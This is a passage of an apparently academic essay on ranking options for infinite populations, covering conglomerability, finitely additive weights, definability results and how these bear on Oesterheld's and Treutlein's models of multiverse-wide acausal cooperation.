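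Wilkinson concludes that visiting and not visiting Erid are equally good, because the nth life after the visit lies at the same interval from the visit on both planets. But other starting points give different results. Suppose one life begins each year by each planet's own clocks, and we measure from a point on the undisturbed planet's path three years before the visit. The nth life on that planet is n + 3 years away, as measured by a clock that travels there at constant speed. On a planet moving at four fifths of the speed of light, the nth life is √(n² + 10n + 9) years away, which approaches n + 5. Every sufficiently large region therefore contains at least one more life from the undisturbed planet. If we instead extend the moving planet's path backwards and start three years before the visit on that line, every sufficiently large region contains more lives from the moving planet. Wilkinson's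 rule, as stated, leaves the two outcomes unranked.

Wilkinson notes that the assumption about the causal future is controversial under evidential decision theory, in which an agent also considers what its choice indicates about events it cannot affect. If outcomes differ at infinitely many places outside the agent's causal future, as is typical of acausal trade, a region can again contain infinite value.

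Physics could settle part of the dispute. According to Wilkinson, some versions of inflationary cosmology imply that an agent can affect only a finite region, where we can add up the effects. But physics can't settle whether where someone lives should affect how the group ranks its options. Anyone who accepts Permutation Invariance holds that it should not, however natural it is to order people by location.

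### Averages within groups

Suppose we label the individuals with pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n), and a policy gives one unit to everyone with m > n and takes one unit from everyone else. Assume also that finite sets of people have no weight within an infinite group. If we group people by n, only the n individuals with m = 1, …, n lose in group n and infinitely many gain, so each group's average gain is 1. If we group the same people by m, only m − 1 individuals gain in group m and infinitely many lose, so each group's average gain is −1. The compromise's gain for the whole population is a single number, so it can't match the averages from both groupings.

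Bruno de Finetti discussed this problem for probabilities in 1930, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009) explain in *On the Equivalence of Conglomerability and Disintegrability for Unbounded Random Variables*. Weights are conglomerable for a given division into groups if the overall average always lies between the lowest and highest group averages. Dubins (1975) proved in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* that, for bounded lists, weights are conglomerable exactly when the overall average is an average of the group averages.

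The same failure occurs when every group has positive weight, so defenders of finitely additive weights can't attribute it only to groups of weight 0, whose internal averages the overall weights don't determine. Schervish and colleagues give an example due to Dubins with infinitely many pairs. One member of each pair has positive weight, with weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on across the pairs. The other members each have weight 0 but together have weight 1/2. Suppose the members with weight 0 each gain 3 units and their partners each lose 1. Every pair's weighted average is −1, but the overall average is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. Chichilnisky's mixture of a discounted sum and an average can have weights of this kind.

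Natural density gives a similar example in which everyone has the same weight. Each even-numbered individual gains 3 units and each odd-numbered one loses 1, so the long-run average gain is again 1. We now divide the population as follows.

| Group | Winner | Losers | Density of the group | Average gain in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 5, 9, 13, … | 1/4 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3, 11, 19, 27, … | 1/8 | −1 |
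| 3 | 6 | 7, 23, 39, 55, … | 1/16 | −1 |
| k | 2k | every 2ᵏ⁺¹th individual from 2ᵏ − 1 onwards | 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ | −1 |

The groups cover the whole population, but their densities add up to only 1/2. The winners make up the other half, and because each group has only one winner, they don't affect any group's average.

Suppose we treat each group as a single individual whose utility is the group's average. Each of these individuals would then prefer the status quo, but the compromise prefers the policy, which violates Pareto weak preference. Choosing different finitely additive weights would not help, because Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that every set of weights that is finitely but not countably additive fails to be conglomerable for some division into countably many groups. Dubins found that for some divisions, certain weights can't be approximated by weights that are conglomerable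 for that division.

Countably additive weights pass this condition for countable populations, because the contributions of bounded gains have the same total however we group them. Infinitesimal weights fail it as the averages do, because they change each average by only an infinitesimal amount. In the example with pairs (m, n), the order-free sum ranks the policy as better for every group if we group people by n and worse for every group if we group them by m, but it doesn't rank the policy for the population as a whole.

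Whether this is a defect depends on what we want from a compromise. The failure follows from the idea that a gain of one unit for all but finitely many members of an infinite group outweighs a loss of one unit for the rest. Anyone who accepts this can't also hold that whatever is better for every group is better overall, since the policy in the example with pairs would then be both better and worse than the status quo. De Finetti was willing to give up the principle about groups because he wanted to allow uniform probabilities on the whole numbers, which countable additivity rules out. Countably additive probability has a related difficulty with uncountable divisions, where the probability of one event given another of probability zero can depend on which family of events we took the second from.

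With finitely additive weights, every region of an infinite population could reject a policy that a central planner would adopt, even if each region applied the planner's rule to its own members. This failure is easier to accept in a lottery than in a compromise. The dispute is therefore about whether members must be able to work out the compromise region by region. If only one division matters, such as the division into generations, we can choose weights that avoid the failure for that division. For example, if each generation has infinitely many members, we can give the generations countably additive weights and use a long-run average within each. This treats members of the same generation alike, but it discounts later generations.

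### Whether anyone can specify the weights

The construction of finitely additive weights for all sets of individuals used the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of nonempty sets, some function picks one member from each, even if nobody can describe that function. A weaker axiom, dependent choice, allows only a sequence of choices in which each may depend on the ones before. Zame (2007) writes in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that almost all of formal economics and classical analysis requires no more than dependent choice.

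ZF set theory and dependent choice are not enough to prove that the whole numbers have finitely additive weights that total 1 and give every individual 0. Pincus and Solovay (1977), in *Definability of measures and ultrafilters*, describe a model of set theory in which dependent choice holds but no set has such weights.

We can represent each set of individuals by an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and so by a real number. A collection of such sets then corresponds to a set of real numbers. A collection is meagre if it is negligible in a certain topological sense, and it has the Baire property if it differs from an open collection only by a meagre one. Suppose that every collection has the Baire property and that purely finitely additive weights with total 1 exist. Adding or removing finitely many individuals does not change a set's weight. By a zero-one law, the collection of sets with weight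 above 1/2 is therefore either meagre or has a meagre complement. The same is true of the collection of sets with weight below 1/2.

Replacing every set by its complement exchanges these two collections, so both are meagre or both have meagre complements. They don't overlap, so both are meagre. All sets outside some meagre collection therefore have weight exactly 1/2. But we can divide the population into three sets outside that collection, and their weights would add up to 3/2 instead of 1. So if the weights exist, some collection lacks the Baire property. *On the notions of upper and lower density* (2015) also reports this consequence. Greinecker and Nielsen write in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that Saharon Shelah showed in 1984 that dependent choice is consistent with every set of real numbers having the Baire property.

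The full axiom of choice guarantees that weights exist, but not that they can be defined. Pincus and Solovay report that the axiom is consistent with there being no definable weights of this kind, even if the definition may refer to any real number. They add that ultrafilters are even harder to define, so the infinitesimal scores described earlier, which use an ultrafilter, may require more than finitely additive weights do. However, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list notes that an ultrafilter of the required kind is definable in Kurt Gödel's constructible universe, where the axiom of choice also holds. The standard axioms therefore leave open whether a definable ultrafilter of this kind exists.

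### Complete rankings

Similar results hold for rankings that don't come from weights. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking of infinite utility streams that satisfies finite anonymity and ranks one option above another whenever everyone is strictly better off. Zame proves two theorems about such rankings for streams whose entries can be any number from 0 to 1:

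- The standard axioms of set theory with dependent choice neither prove nor refute that such a ranking exists.
- Even with the full axiom of choice, one cannot prove of any definable ranking that it satisfies these conditions.

Both theorems also hold if the only utility levels are 0 and 1, provided the ranking satisfies strong Pareto. With only two levels, the weaker condition is too easy to satisfy, because we can rank the option that gives everyone 1 above all others and treat the rest as equal.

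Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, uses a different method to prove a related result about non-Ramsey collections. A collection of infinite sets of whole numbers is Ramsey if some infinite set of whole numbers has either all of its infinite subsets in the collection or none of them. The existence of a non-Ramsey collection does not follow from the standard axioms and dependent choice. The table compares the three results for complete rankings that satisfy finite anonymity.

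| Result | Possible utilities | Changes that must count as improvements | What the ranking implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zame | all numbers from 0 to 1 | everyone gains | a non-measurable set |
| Zame | 0 and 1 | someone gains and nobody loses | a non-measurable set |
| Lauwers | 0 and 1 | infinitely many gain and nobody loses | a non-Ramsey collection |

Zame's proof for two utility levels uses random profiles. A fair coin toss for each individual decides whether their utility in x is 0 or 1, and separate tosses do the same for y. Suppose the event that x ranks above y has a well-defined probability. Rearranging finitely many individuals in either profile doesn't affect the comparison, so by a zero-one law this probability is 0 or 1. The event that y ranks above x has the same probability. They can't both have probability 1, so x and y tie with probability 1, and some profile z ties with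 almost every random profile. Reversing individual 1's utility in a random profile gives a profile with the same distribution, so it also ties with z with probability 1. But strong Pareto ranks one of the two versions above the other, so they can't both tie with z. The event that x ranks above y therefore has no well-defined probability, which makes the ranking non-measurable.

The proof in the 2009 working-paper version of Lauwers's article uses an infinite set S of numbers as breakpoints that divide the population into consecutive blocks. The "odd" profile gives utility 1 to the odd-numbered blocks, and the "even" profile gives it to the even-numbered blocks. The collection of interest contains every S for which the "even" profile ranks higher. Deleting the first breakpoint swaps the odd and even blocks, except that the first block drops out. If the "even" profile ranked higher, this reverses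 the ranking. If the "odd" profile ranked higher, we may also need to delete finitely many later breakpoints to make up for the lost block, which finite anonymity allows. If the two profiles tied, deleting infinitely many breakpoints can enlarge the odd blocks at the expense of the even ones and break the tie. So every infinite set has an infinite subset that differs from it in whether it belongs to the collection, which makes the collection non-Ramsey.

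Greinecker and Nielsen disprove Zame's further claim that any ranking satisfying finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. They use the axiom of choice to construct a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity and under which two random profiles tie with probability 0. Zame's other theorems don't depend on the mistake.

Infinitesimal weights yield a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so the theorems of Zame and Lauwers apply to them. Those theorems don't apply to extensions of the long-run average, which can be indifferent to a change that benefits everyone, but Pincus and Solovay's result does. Countably additive weights and the partial rankings are not subject to any of these results, because we can write them down explicitly.

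These obstacles arise only if the compromise has to rank every possible list of utilities. If the group can instead arrange its options in a sequence, it can start with the lists that have a long-run average and add the options' profiles one at a time, choosing the midpoint of the allowed range at each step. This doesn't require the axiom of choice. If we start with the list that gives 1 to the members of the leading-digit set and 0 to everyone else, the midpoint of 1/9 and 5/9 gives the set weight 1/3. Counting individual i as 1/i of a person gave it about 0.301. A policy that gives each member of the set one unit and takes 0.45 units from each other person is better than no change under the first weight and worse under the second. Both rules are explicit, but the group's members still need a reason to choose the same one, and that reason is hardest to find when they can't communicate.

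## Compromise among infinitely many acausal trading partners

Partners in acausal trade cannot settle on an arbitrary rule by talking to each other, as members of an ordinary group can, so each has to work out alone which compromise the others are following.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) uses a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who answers D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C. But if everyone answers D, each player gets $5, and if everyone answers C, each gets $38. Players who know that they think alike can expect their answers to match, which gives each a reason to answer C. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

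Oesterheld argues that civilisations too far apart to interact face a similar choice. A very large universe probably contains many civilisations that reason alike but have different goals, and some of those goals concern what happens everywhere. A civilisation that serves the others' goals when this requires little sacrifice gains evidence that they do the same. The argument requires a decision theory that counts such evidence. Causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, recommends D.

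### One weighted sum for every partner

Suppose there are two value systems, A and B, and two equally common kinds of civilisation. Civilisations of the first kind hold B, and each can make 3 units for A or 2 for B. Civilisations of the second kind hold A, and each can make 2 units for A or 3 for B. If every civilisation serves its own values, each pair with one civilisation of each kind makes 2 units for A and 2 for B. If every civilisation serves the other value system, each pair makes 3 units for A and 3 for B.

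To find a general rule, Oesterheld looks for a single compromise utility function that all partners could adopt. He assumes Pareto weak preference and argues that a partner loses nothing by accepting this assumption. By Harsanyi's theorem, the compromise is then a weighted sum of the partners' utilities with nonnegative weights.

He also proves that if every partner's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each civilisation, so is the compromise. Each civilisation can then maximise its own part of the sum without knowing what the others do. Some value systems don't fit this assumption. For example, someone who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere gains nothing from a second proof.

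In the example, let w be the weight on A and 1 − w the weight on B. Civilisations that hold B make units for A when 3w > 2(1 − w), which means w > 0.4. Civilisations that hold A make units for A when 2w > 3(1 − w), which means w > 0.6. With any common weight between 0.4 and 0.6, each pair makes 3 units for A and 3 for B. If those that hold B use w = 0.3 and those that hold A use w = 0.7, each pair makes only 2 units for A and 2 for B.

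Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a general result of this kind, again for utilities that are sums of separate contributions. If all players maximise the same sum with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two players use different weights and the limits on what each can produce form smooth curves, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. In the example, each civilisation has only two options, so partners with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 still make the right choices.

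### Proposals for the weights

Harsanyi's theorem also allows a partner to put all the weight on its own values. Oesterheld rejects weights biased towards oneself because they leave gains from trade unused. Suppose two partners in symmetrical situations can each take x units for themselves or give x + ε to the other. If both favour themselves even slightly, both keep the x units when ε is small enough, although both would do better by giving.

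Equal weights are the simplest impartial choice. Oesterheld supports them with the idea of an original position, in which nobody knows which place in the universe they will occupy. However, equal weights need a common utility scale, and Oesterheld objects that setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1 favours some partners over others. If one partner cares mostly about a rare state of the world and another divides ordinary outcomes into good and bad, nearly every decision will favour the second partner.

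He proposes instead that everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise. This leaves open what baseline to measure the gain from, and whether common value systems should gain more. He considers it promising to normalise by variance, scaling the partners' utility functions so that they all have the same variance across outcomes.

The weights also depend on when the partners choose them. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a distant machine that makes either only strawberry cake or only vanilla cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each agent can send one portion to itself or 1.2 portions to the other.

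If the agents fix equal weights before learning the flavour and the machines make vanilla, agent 2 gets all 2.2 portions, worth 4.4 units, and agent 1 gets nothing. If they choose weights after learning the flavour, weights of 2 and 1 lead each to send cake to the other, so agent 1 gets 1.2 units and agent 2 gets 2.4. But if both flavours are equally likely, fixing the weights beforehand gives each agent an expected 2.2 units, compared with 1.8 for waiting and 1.5 for not cooperating. Oesterheld therefore recommends committing to weights before learning which partners the weights favour.

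Treutlein argues against choosing weights by normalising utilities, because this can leave a partner worse off than having no compromise. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility so that player 2 gains 3. Player 2 can only make a change that would lower player 1's utility by 3 and player 2's by 1. Across the four combinations of actions, both players' utilities have the same variance, so variance normalisation gives them equal weights. Under those weights, the best outcome is for player 1 to give up the unit and get nothing in return, because player 2 is already doing what is best for player 1.

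He prefers to choose the outcome first and work out the weights afterwards. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Multiplying one player's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the chosen outcome doesn't depend on the utility scales.

### Types and beliefs

Partners know little about each other, so Treutlein assigns each of n players a type, which describes the player's values and circumstances. Write p(t′ | t) for the probability that a player of type t gives to another player being of type t′. If type t takes the action α(t), a player of type t has the expected utility

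v(t, t) + (n − 1) × the sum over all types t′ of p(t′ | t) × v(t′, t),

where v(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type t′ provides to one of type t by taking α(t′). The first term is what the player produces for itself. When n is large, the second term is so much larger that the player can ignore the first.

Cooperation is therefore worthwhile for type t if the expected gain from other types' cooperation is at least as large as the expected loss from its own type's. In the example with two kinds of civilisation, let p be the probability a civilisation assigns to another civilisation being of the other kind. Cooperation gains it 3 units from each civilisation of the other kind and loses it 2 for each of its own kind, so cooperation is worthwhile if 3p ≥ 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.4.

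Treutlein includes in these probabilities doubts about whether other players reason similarly. Such doubts may be larger for some types than for others. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Suppose the evidence a civilisation's choice gives about the other kind is only c times as strong as the evidence it gives about its own. The condition becomes 3pc ≥ 2(1 − p). With p = 0.5, cooperation is worthwhile only if c is at least 2/3.

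### What changes when the partners are infinitely many

Oesterheld and Treutlein both assume finitely many agents. Oesterheld notes that the universe may be infinite and that this severely complicates any view that sums value across it, but he expects a solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case. Treutlein calls his assumption a problem, since an infinite universe is the most likely case in which there are enough partners, but he finds it plausible that a solution would leave his conclusions unchanged. He is more concerned that there may be a continuum of agents with a continuum of value systems, which might lead to new kinds of problems.

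The proposals for choosing weights don't extend directly to infinitely many partners. Normalising by range or variance fixes the scale of each partner's utilities, but infinitely many partners can't all have the same positive weight if the weights sum to 1. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the partners' gains, has a similar difficulty. With infinitely many partners, the product is infinite if every partner gains 2 units and zero if every partner gains half a unit. We could replace the product with a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, but this again requires weights.

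How serious this is depends on whether infinitely many agents hold finitely many value systems, there are infinitely many value systems, or the compromise covers every possible agent.

### Finitely many value systems

Suppose there are only two value systems, A and B, each held by infinitely many civilisations. Civilisations with the same value system rank options alike, so unanimity among all of them is the same as agreement between two utility functions, and Harsanyi's finite theorem applies. Weights on A and B therefore exist, and under strong Pareto they can both be chosen positive. The only remaining difficulty is deciding what the weights should be.

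Now suppose every civilisation can produce either 3 units for A or 2 for B, whichever values it holds. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the compromise favours A when 3w > 2(1 − w), which means w must exceed 0.4. Suppose also that partners agree on a common scale for the two kinds of unit and want each value system's weight to match the share of partners who hold it. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, similarly describes the ideal compromise as reflecting the distribution of values among cooperators.

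If A's share of the first n civilisations tends to 0.5, the compromise favours A. But suppose the holders of A are the civilisations whose number begins with the digit 1, so that A's share swings between about 1/9 and 5/9. A compromise among the first 1,000 civilisations favours B, because A's share is 11.2 per cent. Among the first 2,000 it favours A (55.6 per cent), and among the first 3,000 it favours B again (37 per cent). The answer keeps changing as n grows, because A's share is above 0.4 whenever n is between about 1.48 and 2.78 times a power of ten. The table sets out the four positions on this case.

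| Rule | A's share tends to 0.5 | A's share swings between 1/9 and 5/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Countably additive weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | depends on who comes early in the list | A, because civilisation 1 holds A and has half the weight |
| Long-run average | A | undetermined |
| Infinitesimal weights | A | depends on the ultrafilter |
| Order-free sum | unranked | unranked |
| Overtaking | A | unranked |

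The order-free sum cannot rank the options even in the simple case, because infinitely many civilisations prefer each one. It can still rank trade that benefits everyone above no trade. In the earlier example with two equally common kinds of civilisation, holders of A and holders of B both prefer 3 units each to 2, so every rule in the table ranks cooperation higher.

Under any rule, partners also need a reason to take part. If every civilisation in the present example makes units for A, the holders of B get nothing, although each could have made 2 units for B on its own.

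### Infinitely many value systems

The finite theorem does not apply to infinitely many value systems, but the results for infinite groups do. Finitely additive weights exist if there is a common improvement and utilities are bounded when measured relative to each individual's gain from it. Treutlein's assumption that some outcome leaves every player better off than no agreement guarantees a common improvement. But utilities may be unbounded on this scale, for example if partner i gains 1/i units from trade and has 1 unit at stake in other decisions. Suitable weights may then not exist.

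The theorem restated by Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey applies to Treutlein's continuum of value systems if the value systems form a closed interval, utilities vary continuously, and there is a common improvement. Finitely many value systems can then reproduce the compromise's ranking of lotteries over any finite set of policies. This supports Treutlein's suggestion that one might approximate a continuum by finitely many types, but the theorem doesn't show which value systems to include.

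Here too, each value system's weight may be the share, or density, of civilisations that hold it. If half of all civilisations hold system 1, a quarter hold system 2, an eighth hold system 3 and so on, these shares total 1. Each system then has a positive weight, although each civilisation has weight 0. If every civilisation has its own value system, each system has density 0, and weights that match densities are purely finitely additive.

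In this last case, suppose a civilisation can give 1 unit to value system k alone or 0.001 units to every value system. Under weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, giving to k alone is better if k is 9 or less, because 1/2⁹ is about 0.00195, which is more than 0.001. Giving to every system is better if k is 10 or more. Under the long-run average, infinitesimal weights and the order-free sum, giving to every system is better whatever k is. This agrees with one of Oesterheld's practical rules, which is to try to benefit many value systems at once.

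### All possible agents

The widest compromise would include every possible agent. If every utility function belongs to some possible agent, then whenever one agent prefers x to y, another prefers y to x by the same amount, so no change is better for everyone. Harsanyi's theorem then requires only that the compromise maximize expected utility, because any compromise utility function belongs to some possible agent, and we can reproduce it by giving that agent all the weight.

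The weights alone therefore determine what the compromise recommends. Here they are a prior, an assignment of probabilities made before seeing any evidence. If the prior gives each utility function the same probability as its reverse, the compromise is indifferent between all options. To get any guidance from it, partners must judge some values to be more common than others. Oesterheld looks for evidence of this in biological and cultural evolution.

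Countably additive weights fit this version well, because an ordinary prior over countably many types has this form. Someone who wants to treat all the types alike needs either a finitely additive prior that gives each type probability 0 or a prior that gives each type the same infinitesimal probability. Someone unsure which prior to use can take a set of priors and rank two options only when all of those priors agree on the ranking. The order-free sum doesn't use a prior, and if all possible utility functions are included, it leaves any two options unranked unless everyone is indifferent between them.

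A different difficulty arises if every possible world, and so every possible agent, is real. Oesterheld notes that everything then happens in some world whatever anyone does, so no action seems better than another.

### Do credences over types solve the problem?

One could reply that infinite populations do not require unusual weights. No partner knows who the others are, so each needs credences, or degrees of belief, about their types, and a compromise weighted by these credences is an ordinary expected value. In the example where every civilisation can make 3 units for A or 2 for B, someone who thinks A's share is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6 has an expected share of 0.45 and should favour A. Treutlein's model works the same way, except that its population is finite. Dividing his formula by n − 1 gives an average contribution per partner, which stays finite however large n becomes if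 there are finitely many types.

The reply is strong because partners need such credences to decide anything. But it assumes that credences are countably additive, that utilities are on a common scale and that utilities don't grow so fast that the expected value diverges. It also assumes that "the probability that a partner is of type A" is well defined. This has to mean something like the probability that a randomly chosen partner holds value system A, because the probability that some partner holds it may be close to 1 for every value system in a large enough universe. But choosing a partner at random from an infinite population requires weights on that population.

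The choice of weights hardly matters if each civilisation's type is an independent draw with the same probabilities. But if A's holders are the civilisations whose number begins with 1, even someone who knows everything about the population has no determinate credence that a random partner holds A. Any credence from 1/9 to 5/9 is compatible with the shares of A's holders among the first n civilisations as n grows, so the compromise could favour either A or B.

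Oesterheld's original position has the same requirement. Someone who doesn't know which of infinitely many places they will occupy can give each place the same probability only if that probability is zero or infinitesimal.

Finally, the reply requires partners to have similar credences. Treutlein assumes that all types start from a common prior and calls relaxing this assumption an important area for future work. Partners with different priors would maximise different sums, and the result might not be Pareto optimal.

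### One act and a shared policy

Value systems that care about the whole universe have to combine value across infinitely many regions before they can compromise with each other. This is already difficult, because if, whatever anyone does, infinitely many civilisations produce something that A values, A's total is infinite under every option. Toby Ord writes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that his hyperreal approach needs substantial further development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.

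Suppose A and B instead rank options by the long-run average number of units that civilisations make for them. Each civilisation reaches only a finite region, so switching one civilisation from B to A doesn't change either average. If each partner instead cares only about its own region and the compromise averages over partners, the switch doesn't change that average either. So in both cases, a single act has no weight in the compromise.

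Oesterheld's result about separate contributions is therefore also no longer useful. The compromise rises by 3w when every civilisation makes 3 units for A, but each civilisation's own contribution is zero. Trying to maximise its contribution doesn't help a civilisation choose what to do, because every choice contributes the same amount.

The compromise can again guide a civilisation's choice if partners' choices are correlated. Suppose a civilisation's choice settles what every member of a set S does, and that S has density d > 0. Choosing A then adds 3d to A's average, and choosing B adds 2d to B's. The compromise compares 3dw with 2d(1 − w), so it favours A if w exceeds 0.4, whatever the value of d. The choice therefore matters even if only one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ belongs to S, and partners needn't agree on how large S is.

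Oesterheld comes close to this point when he describes superrational cooperation as a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls class action, through which agents can affect an infinite amount of value although each has only a finite causal impact. The link to purely finitely additive weights is an inference. Under such weights, an infinite class isn't always enough. If S contains only the civilisations numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it is infinite but has density 0, and its shared policy has no weight.

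Imperfect correlation makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If choosing A makes each other member of S one percentage point more likely to do the same, the expected effect is 1% as large, and A still needs a weight above 0.4. If partners are mostly correlated with those who share their values, as DiGiovanni argues, S may consist mostly of holders of one system. This doesn't change that system's weight, but it weakens the evidence that holders of the other system will cooperate in return.

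Under infinitesimal weights, one civilisation's choice has an infinitesimal effect, so A again wins if w exceeds 0.4. Countably additive weights on regions give the choice a positive effect, which may be very small if the civilisation's region comes late in the list.

### Agreeing on weights without contact

Oesterheld also considers games in which partners must coordinate. In one, adapted from Hofstadter, twenty players can each reply to a letter, and if exactly five do, those five win a billion dollars each. If all the players use the same random strategy, the best they can do is reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. But if each player's letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back, they can all decide, before looking, to reply only if their number is from 1 to 5. This choice is a Schelling point, an option that players can expect each other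 to pick because it stands out. Exact copies could settle on any five numbers, since they would all pick the same ones, but less similar players need an obvious choice.

Weights that no rule specifies, such as those that come from an ultrafilter, can't serve as a Schelling point, because a partner can't expect others to arrive at an object that nobody can describe. So even exact copies couldn't use such weights, because they all follow the same procedure and no procedure would lead them to one particular ultrafilter. They could all accept the theorem that ultrafilters exist and still not know whether to favour A or B.

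Explicit rules avoid this problem, but different rules can lead to different compromises. The two rules that gave the leading-digit set weights of about 0.301 and 1/3 both favour B in the example, since A is better only if the set's weight exceeds 0.4. But if each civilisation could make 4.25 units for A instead of 3, the threshold would fall to about 0.32, so the first rule would still favour B and the second would favour A.

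Partners who have never been in contact also lack the common numbering of civilisations that both rules need. This makes Permutation Invariance, which Goodman and Lederman assume for their theorem, easier to defend here than in many other settings. But the order-free sum, which satisfies Permutation Invariance, can't choose between A and B when each has infinitely many holders.

Partners could instead list value systems from the simplest description to the most complex. CLR expects simple value systems, such as versions of utilitarianism, to be widely known and complicated ones to be known only to a few, so this rule might stand out to many partners. It would also favour partners with simple values. The post warns against "superrationalizing", which means choosing a rule because it benefits one's own value system while expecting others to adopt it for neutral reasons. In its example, holders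 of popular values settle for crude reasoning about the compromise, while holders of obscure values take special care to protect minorities. Each group wrongly assumes that the others will reason as it does.

Partners can sometimes get most of the gains from compromise even if their weights agree only roughly. Suppose two civilisations can each make any amounts a for A and b for B with a² + b² = 1. If both weight A and B equally, together they make about 1.41 units for A and the same for B. If one weights them 4 to 3 and the other 3 to 4, they make 1.4 units for each of A and B, a loss of about 1 per cent. But if one puts all its weight on A and the other all its weight on B, they make only 1 unit for each, about 29 per cent less than with equal weights. If partners use different lists, or different extensions of natural density, their weights may not be even roughly the same.
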